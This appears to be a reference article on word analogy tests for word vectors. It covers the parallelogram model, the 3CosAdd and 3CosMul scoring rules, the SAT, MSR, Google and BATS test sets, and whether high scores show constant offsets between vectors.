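# Word analogy tests and the evidence for linear relations between word vectors

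## Word vectors, offsets and the analogy question

A word analogy test is a set of questions of the form "man is to woman as king is to what?" A computer program answers them by adding and subtracting word vectors, also called embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent one word. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig showed that this arithmetic gives the right word far more often than guessing would. Many researchers concluded that a relation between words, such as male to female or singular to plural, corresponds to a constant direction among the vectors, and analogy scores became a standard measure of vector quality. Whether the scores support that conclusion depends on details of the test that are not apparent from the king example.

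### How a word becomes a vector

Word vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis, an idea from the linguistics of the 1950s: words with similar meanings turn up in similar surroundings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the word *ongchoi*. Someone who has never heard of ongchoi, but reads that it is delicious with garlic and superb over rice, and who has seen spinach and chard in the same company, will guess that it is a leafy green. (It is water spinach.)

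A program can make a similar guess by counting. For three words in Wikipedia, Jurafsky and Martin list how often *pie*, *data* and *computer* occur nearby:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector, and one can picture it as an arrow from the origin of a three-dimensional space. The usual way to compare two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them:

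cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the dot product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine between *information* and *digital* is 0.996, and between *information* and *cherry* it is 0.018. Common words have larger counts and so longer vectors, and dividing by the lengths removes this effect. The counts for *information* are about twice those for *digital*, but the cosine between them is still close to 1.

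Most of the vectors in analogy research come from prediction instead of direct counting. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced the two methods behind word2vec, the best-known software for making them. One of the two, skip-gram, goes through a text and uses each word to predict the words around it. In a faster variant from Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, the program only has to tell real neighbours from words drawn at random. It starts with random vectors and estimates the probability that a word c is a neighbour of a word w as

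P(c is a neighbour of w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · w))

where the vector for c comes from a second set, which the program keeps for words in their role as neighbours. When the text contains "a tablespoon of apricot jam", the program shifts the vector for *apricot* so that its dot product with *jam* goes up, while its dot products with some random words, say *Tolstoy* and *matrix*, go down. After millions or billions of such steps, words that keep similar company have similar vectors.

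A word's vector typically has between 50 and 1,000 numbers, none of which has a clear meaning by itself. Each word has only one vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Nothing in the training concerns analogies, as Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) stress in *Parallelograms revisited*. The success of the arithmetic therefore surprised people, because the training rewards similarity between single words, yet the vectors also seemed to capture relations between pairs.

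### The parallelogram

The geometric picture of analogy is forty years older than word2vec. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed that people store concepts as points in a space, and that an analogy holds when the step from the first concept to the second has the same length and direction as the step from the third to the fourth. They tested this with 30 mammals, which had been given positions in a three-dimensional space based on earlier ratings of how different the animals seem from one another. They calculated the ideal answer point for 30 problems such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", and 35 students ranked four animals as answers to each. About 71% of first choices went to the animal nearest the ideal point and under 5% to the farthest, compared with the 25% each would have received from guessing.

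Some notation makes the idea exact. An analogy question gives a pair a, a* and a third word b, and the task is to find b*. Written out, it is a : a* :: b : b*, for example man : woman :: king : queen. The offset of a pair is the difference between its two vectors, a* − a. If a relation has the same offset in every pair, then b* − b equals a* − a, and therefore

b* = b + a* − a

The four points are then the corners of a parallelogram, with the two offsets as opposite sides.

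In practice there is hardly ever a word exactly at the point b + a* − a, so the program has to look for one close by. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, gave the usual procedure the name 3CosAdd:

answer = the word w with the highest cos(w, b + a* − a)

The search covers the whole vocabulary except a, a* and b, which standard practice excludes. An answer is correct only if it is exactly the expected word, so a synonym counts as wrong.

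Here is the calculation with made-up vectors of two numbers each. Let *man* be (1, 3), *woman* (3, 3) and *king* (1, 6). The offset from *man* to *woman* is (3, 3) − (1, 3) = (2, 0). Adding it to *king* gives the point (3, 6). Suppose that the rest of the vocabulary consists of *queen*, *prince* and *apple*:

| Candidate | Vector | Cosine with (3, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| queen | (2, 5) | 0.997 |
| prince | (1, 5) | 0.965 |
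| apple | (6, 1) | 0.588 |

*Queen* scores highest, so the question counts as correct. But the offset from *king* to *queen* in this example is (2, 5) − (1, 6) = (1, −1), which points 45 degrees away from the offset between *man* and *woman*, so the four words do not form a parallelogram. *Queen* was chosen because it lay in roughly the right area and no other candidate lay closer. With a real vocabulary of many thousands of words, a correct answer is much harder to get by luck. Still, 3CosAdd only requires b* to score higher than the other candidates, which is a weaker condition than having parallel offsets.

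### The claim of 2013

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig claimed in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013) that each relation has its own vector offset, which is the same for all word pairs with that relation. Their vectors came from recurrent neural networks, which processed text word by word and predicted the next word. The training text was 320 million words of broadcast news, with a vocabulary of 82,000 words.

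The main test had 8,000 questions about the grammatical forms of adjectives, nouns and verbs. The best vectors, a composite of several networks with 1,600 numbers per word, got 39.6% of them right. Guessing from the vocabulary would get a small fraction of a percent. Latent semantic analysis, an older technique that compresses a table of word counts, got at most 16.5% after training on the same text. The neural vectors' accuracy rose with their size, from 16.2% with 80 numbers per word to 28.5% with 320 and 34.7% with 640.

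The vectors therefore contained information about grammatical relations, and more of it than earlier vectors did. However, accuracy varied widely around the average. With the best vectors, it was 62.2% on verb questions but only 29.2% on noun questions and 23.9% on adjective questions. If every relation had one exact offset, the failures on adjectives would need another explanation, such as too little training text.

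Mikolov, Yih and Zweig also tested relations of meaning, using questions where the program rates how well word pairs fit a relation, and the neural vectors again did best. The two word2vec papers of the same year added questions about facts, such as capitals and currencies, and supplied several of the best-known examples. For example, subtracting *big* from *biggest* and adding *small* leads to *smallest*, and *Madrid* minus *Spain* plus *France* is closer to *Paris* than to any other word. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues described many such patterns as "linear translations", meaning that adding a fixed vector moves one from a word to its partner.

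There is a theoretical reason to expect something like this. For any word, such as *throne* or *beard*, we can compare how often it occurs near *king* with how often it occurs near *queen*. If the ratio is always the same as the ratio for *man* and *woman*, the parallelogram is exact for vectors that list the logarithms of these frequencies for all possible neighbours. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so *king* minus *queen* equals *man* minus *woman* in every entry.

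In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) model each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and assume that every attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. Vectors derived from the logarithms of co-occurrence then satisfy the analogy equation exactly. This result depends on the independence assumption. If being feminine affected the neighbours of royal words and ordinary words differently, the offset between masculine and feminine words would differ between the two groups. The model's analogy accuracy remains high under a fair amount of random noise, and its predictions agree well with statistics from Wikipedia. But part of that agreement is with scores on a word analogy test, so it is not independent evidence that such scores measure constant offsets.

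### From a high score to constant offsets

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, uses the pair *debug* and *debugging*. If a constant offset separates verbs from their *-ing* forms, then adding the offset of this pair to *scream* should give a point near *screaming*. Researchers usually infer the converse, that a correct answer shows a constant offset. A high score does need an explanation, since guessing almost never succeeds in a large vocabulary. Constant offsets are one possible explanation, but Linzen points out that the result of the cosine search also depends on which other words happen to lie near that point.

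The inference matters today because researchers reason in much the same way about large language models, looking for directions in the model's internal vectors that represent relations or properties. Korchinski and colleagues call linear analogies between word vectors the natural precursor of this linear structure, which interpretability and alignment research now draws on. If a simple table of word vectors can score well without constant offsets, a good score can mislead researchers about a language model too.

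Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, reject two assumptions behind analogy testing. The first is that a program should in principle be able to recover any word from the similarity of its relation to a known pair. The second is that the 3CosAdd score reflects how well a set of vectors encodes relations. Inferring from a high score that relations are constant offsets requires five premises.

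1. The questions represent relations in general. A test may consist largely of capitals, plurals and verb forms. Good results on these would say little about synonyms, or about parts and wholes, unless there is reason to think that all relations behave alike.

2. The scoring rule rewards parallel offsets. 3CosAdd compares candidate words with a landing point and never directly measures the angle between a* − a and b* − b. In the made-up example it gave full marks to offsets 45 degrees apart.

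3. The arithmetic finds the answer, not the restriction on candidates. The program may not answer *king* to the question about kings. If b + a* − a usually lies closest to b itself, then the ban on b does some of the work that the score credits to the offset.

4. The offset adds something that nearness alone would not. *Screaming* may well be the nearest neighbour of *scream* already. In that case a program that ignored *debug* and *debugging* altogether would also get the question right.

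5. Parallel offsets belong to correctly matched pairs only. Suppose that the offset from *France* to *Paris* is parallel to the one from *Germany* to *Berlin*. This is evidence about the relation "capital of" only if the offset from *France* to *Rome* is clearly less parallel. Otherwise the shared direction merely separates countries in general from cities in general, and contains nothing about which city belongs to which country.

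Some of the premises matter more than others. If the questions are unrepresentative, the conclusion applies only to the relations tested, though it may still be true of those. If the second, third or fourth premise is false, the damage is greater, because the high score then has a rival explanation. The fifth premise concerns a different step in the argument. Someone who measured the offsets directly, without searching for the nearest word, and found them parallel would still have to show that the offsets of mismatched pairs are less parallel.

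## The test sets and their uneven categories

Most of the evidence about word analogies comes from four sets of questions. The oldest takes its questions from an American university entrance exam and asks for a choice among five answers. Researchers wrote the other three for word vectors, and there the answer can be any word in the vocabulary. ACL Wiki's *Analogy (State of the art)*, a reference page of the Association for Computational Linguistics, lists all four:

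| Test set | Year | Questions | Relations | How to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 2003 | 374 | about one per question | choose one of five pairs |
| MSR | 2013 | 8,000 | 8 | any word in the vocabulary |
| Google | 2013 | 19,544 | 14 | any word in the vocabulary |
| BATS | 2016 | 98,000 | 40 | any word, sometimes with several accepted answers |

The table corrects two of the wiki's figures. The Google set has 14 relations, not 15, and BATS has 98,000 questions, not 99,200. The tests contain such different relations that the same vectors can get 80% on one and under 30% on another.

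### The SAT questions

The SAT is an exam that American universities use in admissions, and its verbal part used to include analogies. Peter Turney, Michael Littman and colleagues collected 374 questions of this type. As Turney and Littman (2005), in *Corpus-based Learning of Analogies and Semantic Relations*, explain, 190 came from a book of real exams, 80 from guidebooks and the rest from websites. Each question gives one pair of words and asks which of five other pairs has the same relation. ACL Wiki's *SAT Analogy Questions (State of the art)* has this sample:

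mason : stone
(a) teacher : chalk
(b) carpenter : wood
(c) soldier : gun
(d) photograph : camera
(e) book : word

The answer is (b), since a mason works stone as a carpenter works wood. Guessing gets 20%.

The wrong choices are also pairs of related words, so picking the most closely associated pair doesn't help. In *Similarity of Semantic Relations*, Turney (2006) tried a program that always picked the pair whose words occur together most often. It scored 11.8%, worse than guessing, and Turney inferred that the exam's writers had chosen the wrong answers to defeat this shortcut. The best method that relied on similarity between single words scored 35.0%. None of the three tests for word vectors has a comparable safeguard.

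Turney and Littman estimated the usual figure for human performance on these questions, 57%, from the average verbal score of college-bound students in 2002. They assumed that analogies were about as hard as the other verbal questions, though the analogies may have been slightly harder. The wiki also lists a score of 81.5% for people recruited online, who voted on the answer to each question.

Turney and Littman's program built a vector for each pair of words instead of using vectors for single words. For each pair it made 128 short phrases, such as "traffic in the street" and "street with traffic", and used the search engine AltaVista to count the web pages containing each one. It added 1 to each count and took the logarithm, and the results formed the pair's vector. "Traffic in the street" and "water in the riverbed" both occur on the web, while "street on traffic" and "riverbed on water"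 hardly do, so the vectors for *traffic : street* and *water : riverbed* have a high cosine. The program chose the pair with the highest cosine and got 47.1% right. It needed 287,232 searches, with a five-second pause after each, and took 17 days.

Turney's latent relational analysis was the best of the early systems. It found its phrase patterns automatically in a large collection of web text, tried synonyms in place of the original words, and compressed the resulting table of counts. It answered 210 of the 374 questions correctly, or 56.1%. The margin of error for a test this small is about five points either way, so the score is indistinguishable from the human estimate. In the wiki's table, which runs to 2017, one later system equals that score and none exceeds it.

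Both programs have a vector for each pair of words, whereas word2vec has one for each word. They never subtract one word's vector from another's, so their results are not evidence for or against constant offsets. The results do show that a program can answer difficult analogy questions without using such offsets.

The format of a test matters as much as its content, and accuracy on a closed choice is not on the same scale as accuracy on an open vocabulary. Turney and Littman also had their program choose each answer from 369 pairs, the right answers to all the questions it could handle. Its accuracy fell from 47.1% to 8.4%, but this is the better result relative to guessing, since it got 31 answers right where chance would give one. Some of the answers marked wrong were also good. For *barley : grain* the exam expected *pine : tree*, and the program ranked *aluminum : metal* and *beagle :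 dog* above it.

### MSR and Google

The MSR (Microsoft Research) test set consists of the grammatical questions from the first paper on vector offsets. They cover comparatives and superlatives, plurals and possessives (*dog* is to *dog's* as *cat* is to *cat's*), and verb forms. ACL Wiki's *Syntactic Analogies (State of the art)* lists accuracies from 5.0% to 60.8% for different sets of vectors in results from 2013 alone. Since MSR has no questions about meaning or facts, even a perfect score would be evidence only about grammar.

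The Google set became the standard test. Mikolov and colleagues wrote a list of word pairs by hand for each relation and combined pairs from the same list into questions. For example, they listed 68 large American cities with their states and made about 2,500 questions by picking two pairs at random. They included only single words, so names such as New York are missing. The set has 8,869 "semantic" questions in five categories and 10,675 "syntactic" questions in nine.

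Combining pairs easily produces thousands of questions, but they are far from independent. In *Word2Vec*, a critical column on the method's popularity, Church (2016) counted only 905 different words in the 19,544 questions, of which only 506 appear as answers. In addition, b alone usually determines b*. There is one possible answer in 85% of cases and at most two in 99.6%. For instance, if b is *Argentina*, the answer is either *Argentinean* or *peso*. Church wrote a "cheating" program that exploited these regularities and scored 98.7%.

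Word vectors do not answer questions this way, because they have no access to the list of pairs. But the repetition still affects how much a score proves, because a poor vector for one city affects every question with that city. The roughly 2,500 questions about cities and states combine just 68 facts, so a small difference in score between two sets of vectors may be due to a few words.

Church also rewrote the 190 real exam questions from the SAT set in the open format. For example, the program had to complete *audacious : boldness :: sanctimonious : ?* from a vocabulary of 300,000 words, with *hypocrisy* as the only accepted answer. The same word2vec vectors that got around 90% on several Google categories got 1% here, and the expected word was among their 20 best candidates only 10% of the time. The format partly explains this, as the experiment with 369 pairs suggests, because an exam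 question that is fair with five choices may have many reasonable answers without them. But the exam questions also differ in content from most of the Google categories, which cover regular grammar or well-known facts.

### What the average hides

The table below breaks the Google set down by category. The first column of scores comes from Church, who used word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The other two come from Levy and Goldberg, who trained neural vectors (from word2vec) and sparse vectors on Wikipedia. The sparse vectors are long lists of mostly zeros, in which each number measures how strongly the word is associated with a particular neighbour in a particular position. Levy and Goldberg scored both types with 3CosMul, which multiplies and divides the word similarities where 3CosAdd adds and subtracts them.

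| Category | Questions | Church, word2vec (%) | Levy and Goldberg, neural (%) | Levy and Goldberg, sparse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | 335 | 83 | 90.51 | 99.41 |
| All capitals | 4,695 | 79 | 77.61 | 92.73 |
| City in state | 2,467 | 71 | 56.95 | 64.69 |
| Currency | 866 | 35 | 14.55 | 10.53 |
| Family | 506 | 85 | 76.48 | 60.08 |
| Adjective to adverb | 992 | 29 | 24.29 | 14.01 |
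| Opposite | 812 | 43 | 37.07 | 28.94 |
| Comparative | 1,332 | 91 | 86.11 | 77.85 |
| Superlative | 1,122 | 87 | 56.72 | 63.45 |
| Present participle | 1,056 | 78 | 63.35 | 65.06 |
| Nationality adjective | 1,599 | 90 | 89.37 | 90.56 |
| Past tense | 1,560 | 66 | 65.83 | 48.85 |
| Plural nouns | 1,332 | 90 | 72.15 | 76.05 |
| Plural verbs | 870 | 68 | 71.15 | 55.75 |

The question counts here come from Church. The first two categories both test the relation between a capital and its country, and they contain 5,030 of the 8,869 semantic questions, or 57%. Adding the questions about cities in states and about currencies brings the total to 8,363, or 94%, so "semantic accuracy" on the Google set almost entirely measures performance on geography and currencies. The remaining 506 questions are about family relations, such as *brother : sister :: grandson : granddaughter*.

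Mikolov and colleagues compared skip-gram with CBOW, the other word2vec method, which predicts a word from the words around it. CBOW scored slightly higher on the syntactic questions, 64% to 59%, while skip-gram scored much higher on the semantic questions, 55% to 24%. Because most of the semantic questions are about places, the second result shows that skip-gram was much better at questions about places, but not that it was much better at capturing meaning in general.

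The Google set leaves out several important relations. It has no questions about synonyms, parts and wholes, or kinds (such as *beagle : dog*). Its "opposite" category only pairs words with their negatively prefixed forms, such as *ethical : unethical*, so it has no pairs like *hot : cold*.

The way of averaging can also decide which vectors look best. Suppose there are K categories, that category k has n_k questions, and that the accuracy on it is p_k. Then

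micro-average = (n_1 p_1 + … + n_K p_K) / (n_1 + … + n_K)

macro-average = (p_1 + … + p_K) / K

The micro-average is the accuracy over all the questions together, so large categories dominate it. The macro-average gives every category the same weight. For Levy and Goldberg's vectors the two disagree:

| | Neural (%) | Sparse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-average | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Macro-average | 63.0 | 60.6 |

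The sparse vectors score 1.5 points higher on the micro-average but 2.4 points lower on the macro-average, and each kind of vector leads in seven of the 14 categories. Levy and Goldberg published only the micro-averages. The macro-averages are this reference's own calculation from their category scores.

The reversal comes mainly from a single category. In the category covering all capitals, the sparse vectors lead by 15 points, or roughly 700 correct answers, but their lead over the whole test is only about 290. Without that category, the neural vectors would lead by about 400. On MSR, the neural vectors have the higher micro-average, 59.1% to 56.8%, but averaging the scores for adjectives, nouns and verbs makes the two nearly equal, at 57.6% to 57.5%.

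Neither average is the correct one. The macro-average keeps the capitals from dominating the score, but it still counts them twice because they fill two categories. Dividing the verbs into more categories would change the result again. Levy and Goldberg's conclusion that the two kinds of vectors recover comparable amounts of relational information holds under both averages, but a claim that one kind is better overall would not.

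The individual categories are more informative. The sparse vectors are better at geography, and the neural ones at most verb forms and family relations. Levy and Goldberg found that the gap on verbs arises partly because the sparse vectors tend to produce very frequent words as answers. Two of these words, *who* and *and*, account for 23.4% of the sparse vectors' mistakes on the past tense. With both kinds of vectors, a wrong answer to a verb question was over ten times more likely to be the wrong form of the right verb than the right form of a wrong verb. The more common error gets the verb right but misses the relation that the offset is meant to supply.

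### BATS

The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) is an attempt at a balanced test. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) chose 40 relations, ten from each of four types, and found 50 word pairs for each relation in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*. Every pair can serve as the example for the other 49, which makes 50 × 49 = 2,450 questions per relation and 98,000 in total. The paper instead prints 2,480 and 99,200, and later descriptions repeat the second figure.

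Gladkova and colleagues also took more care over ambiguous words. The Google set includes *walk : walks*, where both words can be either nouns or verbs. For the grammatical relations in BATS, they left out any word that the dictionary database WordNet lists under more than one part of speech, and took the 50 most frequent pairs that remained. They could not be as strict with the semantic relations, because WordNet also lists *dog* and *cat* as verbs, and a list of animals without such words would consist largely of rare ones like *aardvark*. Where a question has several good answers, BATS often accepts them all, so both *canine* and *mammal* can be correct for *dog*.

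GloVe is a widely used method that fits word vectors to a table of co-occurrence counts. After training on five billion words, its vectors scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. Count-based vectors with the same window and number of dimensions scored 49.9% on the Google set and 15.9% on BATS. Both tests used the vector offset method, so the scoring rule cannot explain the drop. BATS also accepts several answers, which should have made it easier.

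Most of the difference comes from the mix of relations, as the results for the four types show. The scores below are from ACL Wiki's *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)* and are for a slightly different set of GloVe vectors, with a similar overall average of 28.1%.

| Type | Examples | GloVe (%) | Skip-gram (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student : students, strong : stronger, follow : followed | 59.9 | 61.0 |
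| Derivation | life : lifeless, able : unable, create : recreate | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| Word meaning | sofa : couch, up : down, car : engine | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| Facts about the world | Athens : Greece, dog : bark, blood : red | 31.5 | 26.5 |

Offsets work fairly well for inflection (the grammatical forms of one word) and poorly for derivation (new words made with prefixes and suffixes). This surprised Gladkova and colleagues, because derivation often looks just as regular in writing. The low scores for word meaning are also odd, since word vectors do well on tests of word similarity, many of which contain the same sorts of pairs.

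Accuracy also varies within types. The best count-based vectors in the BATS paper got 77% on capitals, but 3% on the sounds that animals make and 0% on where animals live. They got 25% on male and female pairs, the relation behind the king and queen example. In the meaning group, they got 33% on antonyms like *up : down* and 0% on players and teams. A typical mistake was to complete *cherry : red :: potato : ?* with *potatoes*, another form of a word in the question, instead of *brown*.

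Rare words account for some of the failures. Several of the derivation categories consist of infrequent words, which have few examples in the training text. Rarity cannot explain all of the failures, because accuracy was also low in other derivation categories whose words were about as common as those in an easier category.

Gladkova and colleagues leave open whether the vectors lack some relations or the offset method fails to retrieve them. The wiki's editors favour the second explanation for part of the gap, because methods that learn from many example pairs at once do considerably better with the same vectors. A low BATS score is therefore weak evidence that the vectors lack a relation, but better evidence against the 2013 claim that each relation has one constant offset.

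### Questions with more than one right answer

A constant offset is a one-to-one rule, since adding a fixed vector to a word leads to a single point. Many relations are not one-to-one. Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017), in *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain*, give a medical example. Influenza causes nausea, and a fever may come with a cough or with light-headedness. If a test contains both

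flu : nausea :: fever : cough
flu : nausea :: fever : light-headedness

then a program that returns one word must get one of them wrong, however good its vectors are.

The reverse case, in which several words share a partner, is a more basic problem for constant offsets. Stockton and Fresno are both in California. If the offset from city to state were exactly the same for both, then

California − Stockton = California − Fresno

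and so *Stockton* and *Fresno* would need identical vectors. The Google set lists 68 cities, and there are only 50 states, so some of its cities must share one. The offsets in this category cannot all be equal. Word2vec nevertheless gets 71% of its questions right. This is a case where a fairly high score provably goes together with offsets that differ.

A defender of constant offsets can reasonably reply that the offsets need only be approximately equal. If the cities of each state lie close together, their offsets to the state will be almost parallel, which may be all anyone meant by a constant direction. But the claim is then about how close to parallel the offsets are, and accuracy does not measure that.

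Newman-Griffis and colleagues point out two further assumptions in the tests. The first is that the two pairs in a question are related in the same way and in no other way. In *brother : sister :: husband : wife*, the intended relation is male to female, but brother and sister are also siblings, while husband and wife are married, and the offsets may reflect these differences too. The second is that the example pair makes the intended answer clear. In a test of parts and wholes, the answer to *apricot : stone :: trumpet : ?* is *mouthpiece*, although the valves are just as much a part of a trumpet.

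To see how much the one-answer rule matters, they built a test from a large database of medical terms, with 25 relations and 50 pairs for each. About a quarter of its questions have more than one correct answer, and questions about the parts of a body structure have 5.4 on average. They scored five sets of vectors twice, first accepting a single answer and then accepting every correct one. Average accuracy was 10% or 11% with a single answer, and accepting the others raised it by at most one point. Rejecting synonyms and alternative answers is a defect in the tests, but it explains very little of the low scores here.

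Looking beyond the top answer can also help. Newman-Griffis and colleagues used mean reciprocal rank, which gives a question 1 point if the highest-ranked correct answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on, then averages these scores. For the relation between a disease and its cause, this measure was noticeably higher than accuracy, so a correct answer was often near the top of the list even when it wasn't first. For some other relations, the two measures were about equally low, so when the top answer was wrong, the correct ones were usually far down the list.

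### Language models on the same questions

Ushio, Espinosa-Anke and colleagues (2021) later tested three language models from 2018 and 2019 on the same questions, without training them specifically for analogies. GPT-2 and RoBERTa gave the best results, while BERT did no better than word vectors. The models could identify analogies to some extent but struggled with abstract and complex relations, and the results varied a great deal with the model and the settings.

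The RelBERT project distributes multiple-choice versions of the Google and BATS tests, with 500 test questions from Google and 1,799 from BATS. Each question has four choices, so random guessing scores about 25%, and a score of 80% on this version is not directly comparable to GloVe's 80.4% on the original.

Those models are tiny by the standards of 2026, and their weaknesses are mainly of historical interest. By 2025, researchers regularly reported that large language models could solve word analogies without worked examples, though the results could still change with the prompt's wording. Doubts had shifted to the test questions. *Can Language Models Learn Analogical Reasoning?* (2023) argues that many of the Google and BATS questions are trivially easy, especially those on word forms and general knowledge, and that they differ from the analogies psychologists use to test people.

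A language model's written answers to analogy questions are not evidence that it represents relations as directions, however accurate they are. Suppose a model completes *France : Paris :: Germany : ?* with *Berlin*. It has probably read many times in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It then only needs the example pair to recognize that the question is about capitals, and can answer as it would answer "What is the capital of Germany?" It can do this even if the difference between its vectors for *Paris* and *France* does not match the difference between those for *Berlin* and *Germany*.

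Turney's system matched the estimated level of college applicants on the SAT analogy questions by using counts of phrases, without subtracting word vectors. A language model has far more ways to reach an answer than that system did. Its training data may also include the test questions, since the Google questions come with the word2vec software and some of the SAT questions come from public websites.

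Wrong answers are equally inconclusive. A model might have almost perfectly parallel offsets for a relation and still fail because it processed the prompt incorrectly or produced a synonym of the expected word. A word-vector score at least comes from arithmetic on the vectors, even if other things affect it too, whereas a prompted language model's written answer does not reveal its internal vectors. Testing whether the model's relations are directions requires extracting those vectors and comparing their offsets.

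## How the scoring rule changes the result

Anyone can inspect word2vec or GloVe vectors, but the standard analogy test doesn't compare their offsets. It uses a scoring rule to turn the vectors into answers, and 3CosAdd is only one of several rules that researchers have tried. Accuracy can depend heavily on the rule. When Levy and Goldberg applied three rules to the same sparse vectors, accuracy on the Google set was 45%, 68% or under 1%.

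### A balance of three similarities

Levy and Goldberg rewrote 3CosAdd so that the offset disappears from the formula. Suppose that every vector has length 1, as in the original experiments of 2013 and most later ones. The cosine of two such vectors is simply their dot product. For a candidate word x,

cos(x, b + a* − a) = x · (b + a* − a) / |b + a* − a|

Multiplying out the dot product gives

cos(x, b + a* − a) = (cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)) / |b + a* − a|

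The denominator contains only the words of the question. It is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on which one comes first. Therefore

3CosAdd answer = the word x with the highest cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)

For *man : woman :: king : ?*, the program picks a word similar to *king* and to *woman* but not to *man*. This makes the success of the arithmetic much less puzzling, but also makes a correct answer less informative, because a candidate can score highest with one very high similarity and two mediocre ones.

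A different grouping of the same terms shows where the offset went. If o stands for a* − a, then

x · (b + o) = x · b + o · (x − b) + o · b

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, split the score into three terms. One, o · b, is the same for every candidate. The others are x · b, which measures how near the candidate x is to b, and o · (x − b), which measures how well the two offsets match. With skip-gram vectors and the BATS questions, the nearness of b* to b contributed most to the score of the right answer, b*. Matching offsets raised that score for every relation, but almost always by less.

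Two other rules weigh these ingredients differently:

3CosMul answer = the word x with the highest cos(x, b) · cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

PairDirection answer = the word x with the highest cos(x − b, a* − a)

3CosMul is Levy and Goldberg's own proposal, and the 0.001 in its formula only prevents division by zero. PairDirection compares only the directions of the two offsets, so it most closely matches the claim that relations are directions. All of the formulas allow a word from the question as the answer, but most programs exclude those words, as *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019) points out.

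The two results that first supported constant offsets came from different scoring rules. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig used 3CosAdd for their grammatical questions but PairDirection for their questions about meaning. They didn't mention the switch in their paper. Levy and Goldberg discovered it by repeating the experiments, and the original researchers confirmed it.

### Baghdad, Mosul and Iraq

The argument for multiplying is that a sum allows one large term to drown out the others. Levy and Goldberg illustrate this with *London : England :: Baghdad : ?*, where the answer should be *Iraq*. Its main rival is *Mosul*, another Iraqi city. They give these figures:

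| Vectors | Candidate | Cosine with Baghdad | Cosine with London | Cosine with England | 3CosAdd sum | Product, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Mosul | 0.244 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Sparse | Iraq | 0.206 | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| Neural | Mosul | 0.755 | 0.141 | 0.130 | 0.748 | 0.691 |
| Neural | Iraq | 0.631 | 0.130 | 0.153 | 0.655 | 0.736 |

(The neural cosines actually add up to 0.744 and 0.654, which doesn't change the order.)

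With addition, *Mosul* scores highest for both kinds of vectors. It is closer to *Baghdad* than *Iraq* is, and the values in the Baghdad column are large enough to determine the result. The England column provides the evidence that the answer should be a country, but *Iraq* leads there by only about 0.02.

Multiplying the similarities compares their ratios instead of their differences. With the sparse vectors, *Iraq*'s cosine with *England* is 58% higher than *Mosul*'s, while *Mosul*'s cosine with *Baghdad* is only 18% higher than *Iraq*'s. *Iraq* is also slightly closer to *London*, which lowers its score, but it still scores higher than *Mosul*, 0.259 to 0.236.

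The neural vectors are more complicated, because their cosines can be negative. Two negative cosines would multiply to a positive number, and a word unlike both b and a* could get a good score. Levy and Goldberg therefore state in a footnote that they convert each neural cosine c to (c + 1) / 2, which always lies between 0 and 1, before multiplying. But the products they print for *Mosul* and *Iraq* come from the unconverted cosines. With the conversion, *Mosul* wins again:

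Mosul: 0.8775 × 0.565 / (0.5705 + 0.001) = 0.868

Iraq: 0.8155 × 0.5765 / (0.565 + 0.001) = 0.831

These two results were calculated for this reference. The conversion adds 1 to every cosine before halving it, which brings the ratios between small cosines close to 1. *Iraq*'s lead on *England* falls from 18% to 2%. *Mosul*'s lead on *Baghdad* falls from 20% to 8%, which is still enough for *Mosul* to win. The example is sound for the sparse vectors, whose cosines are never negative, but it doesn't illustrate the rule that the footnote describes for the neural vectors.

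The same calculation suggests that 3CosMul with converted cosines is a fairly mild correction to 3CosAdd. Suppose one cosine is near 0.7 and another is near 0.14, and both rise by the same small amount. In 3CosAdd, the two increases count equally. If the program multiplies the raw cosines, the increase in the larger one counts only a fifth as much as the increase in the smaller one. After the conversion, it counts about two thirds as much. The gains should be modest for neural vectors and larger for sparse vectors.

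### Accuracy under the three rules

Levy and Goldberg's results fit this expectation. SemEval, in the last two columns, is a test with a closed list of candidates.

| Rule | Google, neural (%) | Google, sparse (%) | MSR, neural (%) | MSR, sparse (%) | SemEval, neural (%) | SemEval, sparse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | 62.70 | 45.05 | 53.98 | 29.04 | 38.49 | 38.54 |
| 3CosMul | 66.72 | 68.24 | 59.09 | 56.83 | 38.67 | 38.37 |
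| PairDirection | 14.51 | 0.75 | 9.26 | 0.66 | 44.77 | 45.19 |

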